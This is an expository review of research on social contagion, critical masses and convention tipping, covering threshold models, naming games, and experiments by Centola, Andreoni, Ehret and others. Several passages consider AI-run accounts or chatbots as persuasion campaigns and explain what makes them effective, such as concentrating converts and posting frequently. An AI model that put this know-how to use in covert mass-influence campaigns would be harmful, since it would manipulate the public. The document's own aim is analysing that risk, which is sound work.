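The random assignment makes this good evidence that clustering helped, but not that people register only after two of their contacts have. Each network started with one person, so the next to register could have received only one email. If two were required, nobody else would have registered in any of the twelve networks, yet 38% did even where reinforcement was scarce. The result fits a model in which one contact is sometimes enough and a second raises the odds. Registering for a website is also easy. Centola expects people to need more reinforcement before they start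 a diet or get vaccinated, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

*Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which student teams built 39 Twitter bots that passed for human on a quick look and gathered about 25,000 followers. Whenever someone followed one bot, the others tried to attract that person as a follower too, so many people followed several. The bots then promoted eight new hashtags, mostly wholesome ones, such as one encouraging flu jabs, and recorded who retweeted them.

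Mønsted and colleagues compared two explanations of the retweets. In the simple model, each tweet a person sees has the same independent chance of producing a retweet, whoever sent it. In the complex model, the chance of a retweet depends on how many different accounts the person has seen use the hashtag, and it rises steeply around some number. They could not observe which tweets people had seen, so they repeated the comparison under a range of assumptions. The complex model fitted better under all of them, though only slightly when they assumed that people saw very few tweets.

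This suggests that five accounts posting once can achieve more than one account posting five times, which matters for anyone who can easily create accounts. But people were not randomly assigned a number of bots to follow. Those who follow back many strangers may also retweet more readily, which would look like an effect of multiple sources. Retweeting also takes little effort. The analysis measured how people responded to exposures that the bots had arranged, so it doesn't show that a hashtag could keep spreading without them.

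### The dispute over long ties

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, studied a circle like the one above, but let people with only one adopting contact adopt with a small probability q in each round. If q is large enough, replacing local ties with long ones speeds up a complex contagion instead of blocking it.

The behaviour first spreads slowly along the circle through these rare early adoptions. As the run of adopters grows, more long ties lead out of it, until two of them reach the same distant person. That person now has two adopting contacts and starts a new run elsewhere. The number of pairs of long ties from a run of L adopters is proportional to L², and in a population of n, each pair has about a 1/n chance of reaching the same person. The first jump therefore comes when L is around √n, long before the run has gone round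 the circle.

For a behaviour that normally needs two adopters, q must exceed roughly 1/√n. Ignoring a factor that grows very slowly, that minimum is about 1% in a population of 10,000 and 0.1% in a population of a million. For a behaviour that needs four adopters, it is about 3% in a population of a million. Eckles and colleagues note that field studies, including those cited in favour of complex contagion, find substantial adoption among people with only one adopting contact. In their simulations on hundreds of real social networks, adding random ties sped up the spread more than adding ties between friends of friends.

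Centola and Macy had found that long ties still hindered spread when they allowed for chance adoptions. This was because people in their model reconsidered constantly, so anyone who had adopted with too little support soon dropped out. Eckles and colleagues agree that their own result fails under those conditions. It requires adopters to drop out with a probability well below 1/√n per round.

The dispute is therefore largely about whether adoption lasts. Long ties should help spread a purchase or an installed app, since people rarely undo these. They should help much less with a habit or a publicly stated opinion, which people revise whenever they see that no one around them shares it. People who have been persuaded may change back, so the earlier, more pessimistic result may be the better guide to the kind of influence that persuasion experiments measure. The two sides also disagree less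 than their slogans suggest. *Complex contagions* (2022), a later statement of the wide-bridge view, says that wide bridges can span long distances on sites such as Facebook, where many ties may join two far-apart groups.

### Whether influential people matter

A campaign with a limited budget might try to win over the best-connected people first. In Watts's model, how much this helps depends on the network. If S is the share of the population in the largest connected cluster of vulnerable people, someone with k contacts has a chance of about 1 − (1−S)^k of setting off a large cascade. When S is 1%, this is 39% for a person with 50 contacts and 5% for a person with five. When S is 50%, the chances are nearly 100% and 97%, so the extra contacts make little difference.

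In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) simulated cascades while varying both the network and the way people influence one another. Under most of the conditions they tried, large cascades depended on having enough easily influenced people, and highly influential people were only modestly more effective than average ones at starting them. They compare cascades to forest fires, whose size nobody attributes to the spark. They also found exceptions in which influential people mattered more, and concluded that claims about such people need to be specified more carefully.

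When a behaviour needs reinforcement, well-connected people have a further disadvantage. A manager with a hundred contacts will probably hear about a new practice early but will also see many colleagues who have not adopted it. Centola and Macy tested networks with a few such hubs and found that complex contagions became more fragile. In these networks, replacing one tie in a thousand with a random one stopped almost all of them. They also gave some people enough status to convert all their contacts single-handedly, but complex contagions still needed wide bridges to spread. This second result is partly due to their making everyone else less influential to keep average influence constant. A campaign that added persuasive accounts to a network would not have to reduce anyone else's influence.

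### How far things spread online

In these models a cascade can reach nearly everyone. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) traces adoptions in seven online settings, including games, communication services and Twitter. The vast majority of the observed cascades were small and ended within one step of the person who started them. Long referral chains accounted for a tiny fraction of all adoptions.

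Content can become very popular without passing through a long chain of people. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, distinguished broadcasts from long chains by the average distance between all pairs of adopters in the tree of who passed the item to whom. This average is just under 2 if one account reaches 99 people directly, and about 34 if the same 100 people pass the item along in single file. Across a billion instances of sharing on Twitter, popular items spread in many ways, but the average distance was typically low and did not rise with popularity. The size of the largest single broadcast explained most of an item's reach.

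This makes large accounts more important than they are in most of Watts and Dodds's simulations, because they reach many people directly, whether or not those people pass anything on. It also suggests that the number of people exposed to an influence campaign will usually depend much more on the campaign's own broadcasting than on a chain of sharing among its targets.

These findings are limited evidence about norms. Most of the items were links and pictures, which people share with almost no effort, and a change in a demanding custom might spread slowly through channels that no platform records. The Twitter data also predate that platform's ranked feed, which can show a post to people who don't follow anyone who shared it. Still, if long chains are rare even for things that are easy to pass on, a forecast of a long chain for a more demanding behaviour needs separate evidence.

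### When similar friends look like contagion

Adoption can move through a network of friends without one friend influencing another. People tend to befriend those who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily. Two friends who are keen runners may buy the same shoes in the same month because both read the same review.

Homophily, the tendency of similar people to be friends, can produce a pattern that looks like reinforcement from several contacts. Suppose half of a population is sporty, and 40% of the sporty half buy a particular shoe, compared with 2% of the other half. Everyone has two friends, nine out of ten friendships are between people of the same kind, and nobody influences anybody. About 14% of people with no friends who own the shoe own it themselves, compared with 33% of those with one such friend and 39% of those with two. A researcher who did not know who was sporty could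 easily mistake this for a social threshold, when the friends' purchases only indicate whether a person is likely to be sporty.

In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) measured how much homophily was mistaken for influence in a real network. They used daily records of which of an instant-messaging service's 27.4 million users adopted a mobile application, along with detailed data on the users' characteristics and behaviour. They compared people who had friends who had adopted the application with very similar people who did not. They found that earlier methods overestimated influence by 300% to 700%, and that homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion.

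This kind of matching can correct only for recorded traits. Shalizi and Thomas (2011) prove in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that if an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, a friend's past behaviour will help predict a person's later behaviour even without any influence. A larger sample of the same data does not solve the problem, because the friendship itself gives information about the hidden trait.

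Centola's experiment deserves more weight than its small networks might suggest, because participants did not choose their buddies. Similarity between friends therefore cannot explain the difference between the clustered and random networks. Records of a real influence campaign would rarely rule out that explanation. If a political message spread through a community soon after AI-run accounts appeared there, it would be hard to tell whether members had influenced one another or had all been open to the message when it arrived.

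### The same share, scattered or clustered

Suppose a population of 10,000 consists of ten communities of 1,000. Each person has nine randomly chosen contacts in their own community and one outside it, and adopts a behaviour only if at least three of these contacts have. A campaign gets 400 people (4%) to adopt the behaviour. They could be scattered at random across all ten communities, or all belong to the same one.

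| | 400 people scattered | 400 people in one community |
|---|---|---|
| Others with at least one adopting contact at first | about 3,200 | about 1,000 |
| Others with at least three | about 60 | about 460 |
| Final adopters if the 400 never change back | about 490 | 1,000 |
| Final adopters if the 400 also need three adopting contacts to continue | 0 | 1,000 |

Scattering is better for spreading news, because three times as many people hear it in the first round, but it wastes most of the campaign's effort when a behaviour needs reinforcement. If the scattered 400 are a committed minority, they gain only about 90 followers. If they have been persuaded but need support from their contacts to continue, fewer than 1% of them have three contacts who agree, and the behaviour disappears. The clustered 400 make up 40% of their community, so most of them have enough support to continue, and the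 rest of the community soon joins.

A chatbot that changed a few of its users in every town would produce something like the scattered pattern, while a campaign aimed at one online forum would produce something like the clustered one. The models therefore give some reason to worry more about concentrated campaigns than about diffuse ones of the same size. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model of harmful conduct in institutions. Members belong to two groups, one more easily drawn in than the other. An institution that is stable when the groups mix fully can become unstable when members are influenced strongly enough by their own group.

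But clustering also confines the behaviour. In the example it stops at 1,000 people, because nobody in the other nine communities has more than one contact in the converted one. It would spread further only if there were wide bridges between communities, or if enough outsiders were willing to adopt it after seeing one adopter and then keep it up, as in the model of Eckles and colleagues. To reach the whole population, a campaign would have to concentrate its converts enough for them to support one another, in a community with many overlapping ties to the next. A survey that counted only how many people had changed their minds would give the same figure, 4%, in both versions of the example.

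## How a committed minority overturns a convention

The 10% and 25% figures come from research on conventions, where a group already shares a habit and a minority tries to replace it. The threshold models described so far track only how the new behaviour spreads. When people try to coordinate, the old behaviour keeps spreading too, because everyone who uses it successfully has another reason to stay with it.

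### The naming game

Researchers often study this contest with the naming game, a simulation in which agents (simulated people) try to agree on a name for something. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes the simplest version. Each agent starts with an empty list of names. In each turn, the computer randomly picks one agent to speak and another to listen.

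1. The speaker picks a name at random from its list and says it, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the name is not on the listener's list, the listener adds it and the turn counts as a failure.
3. If the name is already on the listener's list, the turn counts as a success, and both agents delete every other name.

Suppose the agents are naming a photograph of a woman. The speaker knows "Mary" and "Susan", and the listener knows only "Susan". Half the time the speaker says "Mary", and the listener then knows both names. The other half, the speaker says "Susan" and then forgets "Mary".

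At first almost every turn fails. A population of 2,000 agents invents about 1,000 names, and the lists grow as these names spread. Eventually the lists overlap enough for many turns to succeed, and agents then delete names quickly until one is left. No name is better than any other, so the winner is random.

### Agents who never switch

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues asked how large a minority must be to undo such an agreement. The 10% figure comes from their simulation. Everyone starts with the name B except a committed share c, who always say A and never learn another name. The other agents follow the usual rules, so each of them knows only A, only B or both. If a, b and m are the shares of the population made up of these other agents in each of the three states, then a + b + m + c = 1.

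In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, the shares change at these rates:

da/dt = −ab + m² + ma + (3/2)cm

db/dt = −ab + m² + mb − cb

These are mean-field equations, which describe averages and leave out random variation. Time is measured in rounds, and in each round an agent speaks once and listens once on average.

In the second equation, the terms −ab and −cb count agents who knew only B and have just heard A, from an ordinary speaker and a committed one respectively. The term mb counts agents who knew both names, heard B from someone who knows only B, and dropped A. When two agents who know both names meet, they always agree on one, and half the time it is B, which adds two agents to b and gives the term m². Turns in which a speaker who knows both names addresses a listener who knows only B contribute no term, because they are as likely to add an agent to b as to remove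 one. In the first equation, (3/2)cm counts agents who knew both names and dropped B after meeting a committed agent. Such an agent drops B whenever it hears A from a committed agent, and half the time when it speaks to one.

For the old name to survive, b has to settle at some level above zero. Setting both rates to zero, and writing z for the square root of b, gives the committed share that would hold b at a given level:

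c = 2(1−z)(z² + z − 1) / (1+z)

A committed share of 4.5% leaves 90% of the population knowing only the old name, and a share of 7.7% leaves 80%. The formula's largest value is 9.79%, the critical value that Xie and colleagues found, and it occurs when b is 65%. If the committed share is any larger, b keeps falling until the old name disappears. Just below the critical value, about 10% of the population is committed, another 10% has switched to A, 16% knows both names and 65% still knows only B, so a survey would show the old convention well ahead.

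In a finite population, even a smaller minority eventually wins by chance, so Xie and colleagues also calculated how long this takes. Below the critical value, the time to consensus grows exponentially with the number of agents. If a group of 100 needed 1,000 rounds, a group of 200 would need about a million. Above the critical value, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a million agents take about twice as long as a thousand. *Social Influencing and Associated Random Walk Models* (2011) attributes most of the waiting time below the critical value to the long period in which the population hovers around the old convention. A minority of 8% could therefore succeed by chance in a small club, but practically never in a large country.

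Xie and colleagues say their model suits opinions that people lose little by changing, or that they change without deliberating. Rensselaer's press release about the simulation leaves out that condition.

### The experiment behind the 25% figure

Centola, Becker and colleagues, in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether real groups tip in this way. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30 members, including the confederates they planted. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. The software repeatedly paired members at random, and both partners typed a name for the face at the same time. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Each then saw what the other had typed, but members never learned who their partners were or how large the group was.

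Every group soon settled on a name. Once at most two participants still deviated from it, the confederates all began typing the same alternative and typed nothing else until the end. Confederates made up between about 15% and 35% of a group. Centola and colleagues ran five trials, each with two groups of the same size, one in which confederates made up less than 25% of the group and one in which they made up 25% or more.

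All five smaller minorities failed. By the final round, an average of 6% of the other members were using the alternative name, and converts kept going back to the old one. The five larger minorities all succeeded. Where confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, 72% to 100% of the others adopted the new name, and at 31% everyone did. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

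If the size of the minority made no difference, the five successes would all fall in the five groups with larger minorities only once in 252 tries. This is good evidence that groups in this setting have a tipping point, but it locates the critical mass only roughly. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, which in a group of 24 is the difference between five confederates and six. The trials were also short, averaging 45 rounds. In simulations of that length, the size needed for success varied between about 20% and 30% because chance still had a large effect.

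Centola and colleagues point out that their results disagree with models that predict a critical mass of 10%. They write that their 25% threshold "is not expected to be a universal value for changing social conventions".

### Why one model gives 10% and the other 24%

In the naming game, agents forget the old name easily. An agent who has heard a new name once is as likely to say it as the old one, and one successful turn then erases the old name. Centola and colleagues instead assumed that people remember what their last M partners said and use whichever name was more common. With M = 12, which fitted their participants, the critical mass in a large population is 24%.

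When people remember 12 encounters, a small minority has much less influence. If 10% of the population is committed and nobody else has switched, fewer than one in 1,000 of the others will have heard the new name often enough to use it. If 25% is committed, about 3% of the others will have. When they switch, the share of people saying the new name rises from 25% to almost 28%, which leads more people to switch and starts the cascade.

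Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, turned this reasoning into a formula. Their opinion response function, Φ(r), is the chance that an ordinary person says the new name when a share r of everything people hear is the new name. The population is in balance when

r = c + (1−c)Φ(r)

This is the equation for a committed minority in a threshold model, with Φ in place of the threshold distribution F, so the same method gives the critical committed share.

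With a memory of three, a person says the new name if they heard it in at least two of their last three encounters, so Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³. At the critical point, (1−r)Φ'(r) = 1 − Φ(r). Substituting Φ'(r) = 6r(1−r) and 1 − Φ(r) = (1−r)²(1+2r) leaves 6r = 1 + 2r, or r = 25%. Φ(r) is then 15.6%, and the balance equation gives a committed minority of c = 1/9, or 11%. Longer memories give larger values of c.

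| Past encounters remembered | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None: any committed share eventually wins |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 5 or 6 | 17% |
| 11 or 12 | 24% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | about 40% |

The values come in pairs because remembering an even number of encounters can produce a tie, and Wyse and Foxall prove that breaking ties with a coin toss has the same effect as remembering one encounter fewer. As memory grows without limit, the critical mass approaches 50%.

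The 25% figure depends on the length of people's memories, M. Centola and colleagues estimated M at between 9 and 13 by checking which value best predicted what participants typed. Across that range, the formula gives a critical mass of 22% to 26%, in line with the experiment. The model predicted about 80% of choices correctly, but this is weaker support than it seems, because for long stretches nearly everyone typed the established name, which many other rules would also have predicted.

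The critical mass also depends on the payoffs. The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) report simulations in which it falls below 10% when people gain twice as much from agreeing on the new name as on the old one. Most campaigns to change a convention involve an alternative that some people like more or less than the existing one, so a figure based on two equally good names may not apply to them.

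A small change in the rules can create a tipping point. With a memory of two, someone who last heard B and before that A is undecided. If they now hear A, they forget the older A and remain undecided. Wyse and Foxall compared this with a version in which undecided people switch to whatever they hear next. The first version has no critical mass, while the formula gives the second a critical mass of about 7%. Their results show that the location of the tipping point depends heavily on how people respond. Yet they conclude from comparing several models that the way people interact has little effect on the dynamics, and that the size of the committed minority mainly matters. That may be fair if it refers only to whether a tipping point usually exists.

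Some members of a population may also be committed to the old convention. In the model with a memory of 12, adding a 5% minority who always use the old name raises the critical mass only from 24.2% to 24.8%. Nearly everyone already uses the old name before the tipping point, so committed defenders add little to what newcomers hear. But they do prevent the new name from becoming universal.

Real people also respond to more than the number of past encounters. Ye and Zino describe an experiment with groups of 12, in which eight to ten people and two to four bots repeatedly chose between two options and saw how many others had chosen each. The bots first supported one option, then all switched to the other. Participants responded to the current majority, but they also tended to repeat their own last choice and to favour an option whose support was rising. The new option won quickly in some groups,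 won after a delay in others, and failed in the rest. Repeating one's last choice works against a minority, while favouring a rising option helps a minority that is already gaining support. A model that leaves out both tendencies could match the average critical mass and still predict a particular group badly.

### When people meet in groups

People also settle conventions in meetings and group chats. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, extended the naming game to groups. One member says a name. If every listener already knows it, then with probability β the group agrees on it and all members drop their other names. If they don't agree, any listener who didn't know the name learns it.

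Iacopini and colleagues ran this model on records of who met whom in a French high school. With β at 0.336, groups that could agree did so only about a third of the time, and one committed person among 327 (0.3%) converted everybody in about 95% of runs. In a comparison run with β at 1, groups always agreed when they could, and the one committed person failed.

It seems odd that people's reluctance to settle on a name should help the minority. When groups agree easily, most of them agree on the majority's name, and anyone who has just learned the new name promptly forgets it. When they agree less easily, people go on knowing both names and pass the new one to others. With 3% of people committed, there were three outcomes:

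- At low β, such as 0.28, both names survived, and the new one became somewhat more common than the old.
- At intermediate β, such as 0.41, the new name took over completely.
- At high β, the old name held, except among the committed people and a few of their contacts.

In Centola's model, by contrast, a longer memory makes people more reluctant to change and strengthens the old convention. The two results are compatible because the reluctance is of a different kind in each model. A person with a long memory has to hear the new name several times before using it, while a person with a low β uses it half the time after hearing it once but doesn't give up the old name. A low critical mass is therefore more plausible where people can easily use two conventions side by side, such as two spellings, than where they must choose one, such as which side of the road to drive on.

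Group size also mattered. When Iacopini and colleagues increased it from two to five, the minority won in a narrower range of β. The range widened again when they increased the size further, towards 40. A larger group is less likely to contain only people who know the new name, but when it does agree, it converts more people at once.

These results come from simulations, and nobody has measured β in a real population. Iacopini and colleagues suggest an experiment in which bots sometimes block an agreement, which would vary β directly. Until someone runs it, the 0.3% figure is evidence that such a small minority can win in the model, but little evidence of how often one would win in a real population.

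### Moving around and speaking more often

In the basic naming game, committed agents meet everyone else at random. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) instead models agents on a grid or a network with mostly local ties. Ordinary agents stayed where they were and copied the convention they had recently seen most often among their neighbours, while committed agents could swap places with a neighbour.

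Shymanski and colleagues spread committed agents evenly over a network. When these agents stood still, they had to make up about 25% of the population for the new convention to reach half of it, but about a tenth as many were enough when they moved even slightly. Agents that stood still rarely had another committed agent close enough to help convert a shared neighbour, while those that moved sometimes met and converted a few agents together before moving on. The even spacing therefore explains part of the difference, since a minority that began in a cluster would have had less need to move.

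In most settings the moving minority eventually won if the simulation ran for long enough, so the threshold was higher when measured after 200 steps than after 5,000. Longer agent memories also raised the threshold. The critical mass in this model is therefore the smallest minority that can overturn the convention in the time available. Shymanski and colleagues caution that their agents have no preferences and never punish one another, so the results apply more to conventions than to norms.

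A minority can also speak more often than everyone else. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that when the committed agents were especially active communicators, they needed an order of magnitude fewer members than a randomly selected minority. Divisions between partisan communities made the consensus harder to overturn. Centola's confederates could not speak more often or choose whom they spoke to, because the software paired them at random like everyone else. A person running automated accounts could have them post constantly and join new groups, so 25% could be too high an estimate of the critical mass for such accounts, even in a setting that otherwise resembled the experiment.

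### What "committed" has to mean

All these critical masses assume that the minority never wavers. Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, relaxed that assumption. In their version of the naming game, a committed agent who hears the opposing name w times in a row becomes an ordinary agent. The critical mass is then approximately

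0.098 + 0.3 × 0.815^w

The last column of the table indicates how stubborn these agents are by showing how many times, on average, an agent would listen before losing its commitment if 90% of what it heard was the opposing name.

| Opposing names in a row before giving up (w) | Critical mass | Average number of times it listens first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 7 |
| 10 | 14% | 19 |
| 20 | 10% | 72 |
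| Never gives up | 9.8% | No limit |

The 10% figure holds if members of the minority hold out for a long time, but it roughly doubles if they give up after seven conversations. The critical mass also rises when some members are less committed than others. If half have a w of 5 and the other half a w of 15, the average is still 10, but the critical mass rises from about 14% to 16%, because the less committed half soon drops out and leaves the rest with too few allies.

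*Network resilience* (2020) suggests that differences in commitment among participants might reconcile the naming game with Centola's experiment. Weakening commitment in the minority is unlikely to explain the gap between them, because the confederates followed instructions and never gave up. The ordinary participants' longer memory explains it more directly.

Commitment can also fade with time, regardless of what people hear. Suppose a campaign creates a committed minority of 12% in a population with a critical mass of 9.8%, and the minority shrinks exponentially. After t half-lives, the committed share is 12% × 2^(−t), which falls to 9.8% at t = log₂(12/9.8) ≈ 0.29. If the half-life is 30 days, this takes less than nine days. To keep the minority from falling below the critical mass for one full half-life, the campaign would have to start with 19.6%.

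A committed minority that shrinks below the critical mass can still succeed if enough other people have already switched. But a minority only just above the critical mass works slowly. In the mean-field equations, a constant minority of 12% takes a little under 30 rounds before as many ordinary agents know only the new name as know only the old one. If members who lose commitment become ordinary users of the new name, a minority that starts at 12% succeeds only when the half-life of commitment is longer than roughly 100 rounds, which is about two years for people who discuss the subject once a week. Whether a persuasive effect lasts long enough therefore depends on both its half-life in days and how often people talk to others about the subject.

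A persuaded person may have no such commitment to begin with. If there are no committed agents in the naming game, subtracting one mean-field equation from the other gives

d(a−b)/dt = m(a−b)

so whichever name has more users gains on the other. A campaign that persuaded people once and left them open to being talked back would need to win over more than half the population, whereas a committed minority would need only 10%. In the model with a memory of 12, the same comparison is 50% against 24%. Even then, to persuade someone in that model means replacing everything they remember of their last 12 encounters. A message that counted as one more encounter would rarely change what they say.

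In Centola's experiment, the confederates were the committed minority, and the participants who tried the new name in the failed trials were a persuaded share. In a group where 20% of partners used the new name and 80% used the old one, a participant who kept using the new name would lose an average of 6 cents per round, while one who returned to the old name would gain 6 cents. The confederates ignored this incentive because they were instructed to. A person persuaded by a chatbot goes back to friends and colleagues who mostly still disagree, and so faces a similar incentive to return to the old view.

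Persuasion could still make some people committed. Niu and colleagues also modelled agents who become committed after hearing their own view several times in a row, and these agents can bring about a consensus too. Converts need to hear from one another for this to happen, which again favours clustered converts over scattered ones, while automated accounts need no such support. If a campaign ran accounts making up 5% of a forum and persuaded another 20% of its members, its committed minority would therefore be 5%. The persuaded members would help for as long as they kept using the new name, but it would be a mistake to count them with the accounts and compare the total of 25% with Centola's result.

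## What tipping fractions have been found outside naming games

In a naming game the competing names are equally good, so players don't care which one wins. With most behaviours, some people prefer the old way and others the new one, and whoever changes first may face disapproval. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, report theoretical estimates of the critical mass from 3% to 40%, but note that most of them concern conventions, not norms that people enforce on one another. A few experiments have tested what happens when people care about the outcome.

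### Groups in which everyone comes to want the change

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) paid 1,020 students in 54 groups to choose repeatedly between blue and green, with a new random partner each period. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour. Later, each student had some chance in each period of starting to earn more from green instead. Everyone knew about this process, and eventually the whole group would have been better off with green.

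There were no confederates in this experiment. Andreoni and colleagues controlled how hard it was to change through the payoffs. Suppose a share q of the group chooses green, a student who prefers green earns b more from it, and a mismatch costs p times the share choosing the other colour. Someone who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1−q and then pays p(1−q), so the expected penalty is p(1−q)². For someone who chooses blue it is pq². Green becomes the better choice once b is larger than the difference between the two, p(1−2q), which happens at

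q = 0.5 − 0.5 b/p

Below this tipping point, only people who think that moving early will speed up the change have a reason to choose green. If b is 40% of p, the tipping point is 30%, and going first is worthwhile for anyone who expects to bring the change forward by 1.5 periods. If b is 14% of p, the tipping point is 43%, and the first mover has to expect to bring it forward by more than six periods. In the distribution of expectations that Andreoni and colleagues fitted to their data, about 55% of people are optimistic enough to go first in the first case and 1% in the second. Their model therefore predicts that groups will abandon blue when the tipping point is below about 35%, and almost never when it is higher.

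| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| High benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
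| Instant information about choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model's predictions were correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. Across all nine conditions, 26 of the 54 groups kept a norm that had become bad for them. When students could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, especially after a mismatch had cost them money. This made it harder for them to leave a norm they no longer wanted.

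The 35% figure describes how difficult a change can be before groups fail to start it by themselves. It is not a critical mass, since no minority of 35% took part in the experiment. A committed minority might well have tipped the baseline groups, but nobody tested this.

The most effective help was a poll in period 14, which let students say which colour they preferred and learn what others wanted. It changed no payoffs, yet five of six groups then switched. Instant information about what others were choosing helped much less, and it reduced the number of attempts to start a change, probably because it showed would-be leaders how few people had joined them. Some of these comparisons are weak because each condition had only six groups. If three of the twelve groups in two conditions were going to switch anyway, all three would be in a given condition about one time in eleven. The results for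 small groups and for rewards could therefore be luck, though the poll's result is much harder to explain that way.

### When the alternative belongs to the other side

Everyone in the colour experiment came to prefer the new norm. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022) tested a case in which people had a reason to dislike the new norm. They ran the experiment around the 2020 US presidential election, with people who felt warmly about one candidate and coldly about the other. Each group contained supporters of only one party. The final sample was 68 groups of about 12, according to the team's own summary, *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*.

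Ehret and colleagues paid randomly paired group members for choosing the same option, and both options paid equally. Once a group had settled on one, the researchers changed the payoffs for a random half of its members, who could then earn a large amount by choosing the alternative, whatever their partners did. The options were labeled @ and # in 35 groups, and with drawings of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden in the other 33. The labels did not affect earnings.

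With neutral labels, the change spread well beyond the half of the group that had new payoffs. The additional spread averaged 69% of the maximum possible, so about 85% of the group ended up choosing the alternative. With the political drawings, the change did not spread beyond that half. Every group had first settled on its own candidate, and after the intervention somewhat fewer than half of the members, on average, chose the opponent's picture. The groups stayed divided and lost money on mismatches until the end.

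The drawings could do so much damage because the intervention, though large, left little margin. In a group of 12, a member whose payoffs have not changed has 11 possible partners. If all six members with new payoffs switch, 55% of those partners use the alternative, and the member does better by switching too. If just one of the six refuses, the share falls to 45%, and the member does better by staying. The intervention gave people an incentive to switch but did not commit them to it, and some refused.

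The experiment is good evidence that a change which tips a group under neutral labels can fail completely when the alternative is a symbol of the other party. It doesn't show that a committed half of the group would have failed to tip the rest. The test was also severe, because the participants were strong partisans and the alternative was a picture of their opponent winning. People with stronger feelings about the two parties were less likely to switch, as one would expect if identity caused the resistance.

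### Which people a campaign converts

The critical mass also depends on who is in the minority. *The promise and the peril of using social influence* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) presents models of how families might abandon female genital cutting. Each family has its own threshold for stopping, and a campaign turns some share of families into a committed minority. The campaign can target the families most willing to stop, those most resistant, or a random sample.

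Efferson and colleagues prove that, if everyone the campaign targets responds, targeting the most resistant families spreads the change at least as well as targeting a random sample, which does at least as well as targeting the most willing families. The most willing would soon have followed others anyway, and targeting them leaves the most resistant families to social influence.

The difference can be large. Take the population from the earlier threshold calculations with a mean threshold of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points:

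| Whom the campaign commits | Share needed to start a cascade |
|---|---|
| The most willing | 36.6% |
| A random sample | 19.6% |
| The most resistant | 18.6% |

If the campaign commits the most willing 30% of people, the next most willing person doesn't join, because their threshold is about 35%. Committing a random 30% instead would win over nearly everyone.

In practice, resistant people are harder to convert. A field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities found that participants who most favoured cutting beforehand responded least. When Efferson and colleagues added this to their model, most of the advantage of targeting resistant families disappeared. Targeting a random sample also worked best when like-minded families mainly knew one another, because every cluster then contained some converts. Scattered converts achieved little in the earlier example because they made up only 4% of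 the population, whereas the campaigns here reached between 10% and 50%, enough for even scattered converts to have other converts around them.

A persuasive message that anyone can ignore will presumably win over mostly people who were already close to agreeing. If those people also have low thresholds for acting, the relevant critical mass is closer to 37% than 20%.

People's preferences before the campaign mattered more than whom the campaign chose. When most families were already inclined to stop, the change spread whatever the campaign did, and when most were strongly opposed, it hardly spread at all. Such opposition may be common on divisive subjects. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a survey that asked 4,086 Americans what share of others would have to support affirmative action before they did so themselves. Many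 answers were at the two extremes, with some people willing to support it even if no one else did, and others opposed whatever anyone else did, so that a cascade couldn't recruit them.

Field evidence also suggests caution, because people can apparently influence one another without the population having a tipping point. The companion article to the paper by Efferson and colleagues, also called *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, describes the puzzle that led to the models. Families in Sudan seemed to care about conforming to local practice, but cutting and non-cutting families lived next door to each other. If conformity alone decided the matter, most communities should have settled on one practice or the other.

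### Fractions read off adoption curves

Everall and colleagues reviewed the research on tipping in social networks and found an average tipping point of 24% in models and 27% in empirical work (28% in one passage of the review). These averages are close to the 25% figure and come from many settings, but how strongly they support it depends on how the team chose the cases and what it measured.

Everall and colleagues began with 60 studies, dropped 21 that covered only simple contagion, and kept about a dozen with enough data to analyse. These included Centola's naming experiment and the colour experiment, so the average does not independently confirm those results. The dozen studies supplied 86 results. The averages of 24% and 27% use only the 59 in which a new behaviour went from a minority to a majority, which leaves out the failures. With the failures included, the average falls to 21%.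 Everall and colleagues put the range in which tipping is possible at 10% to 43%. Only 36% of the empirical tipping events had begun by the time adopters reached 25%, so 25% was usually not enough.

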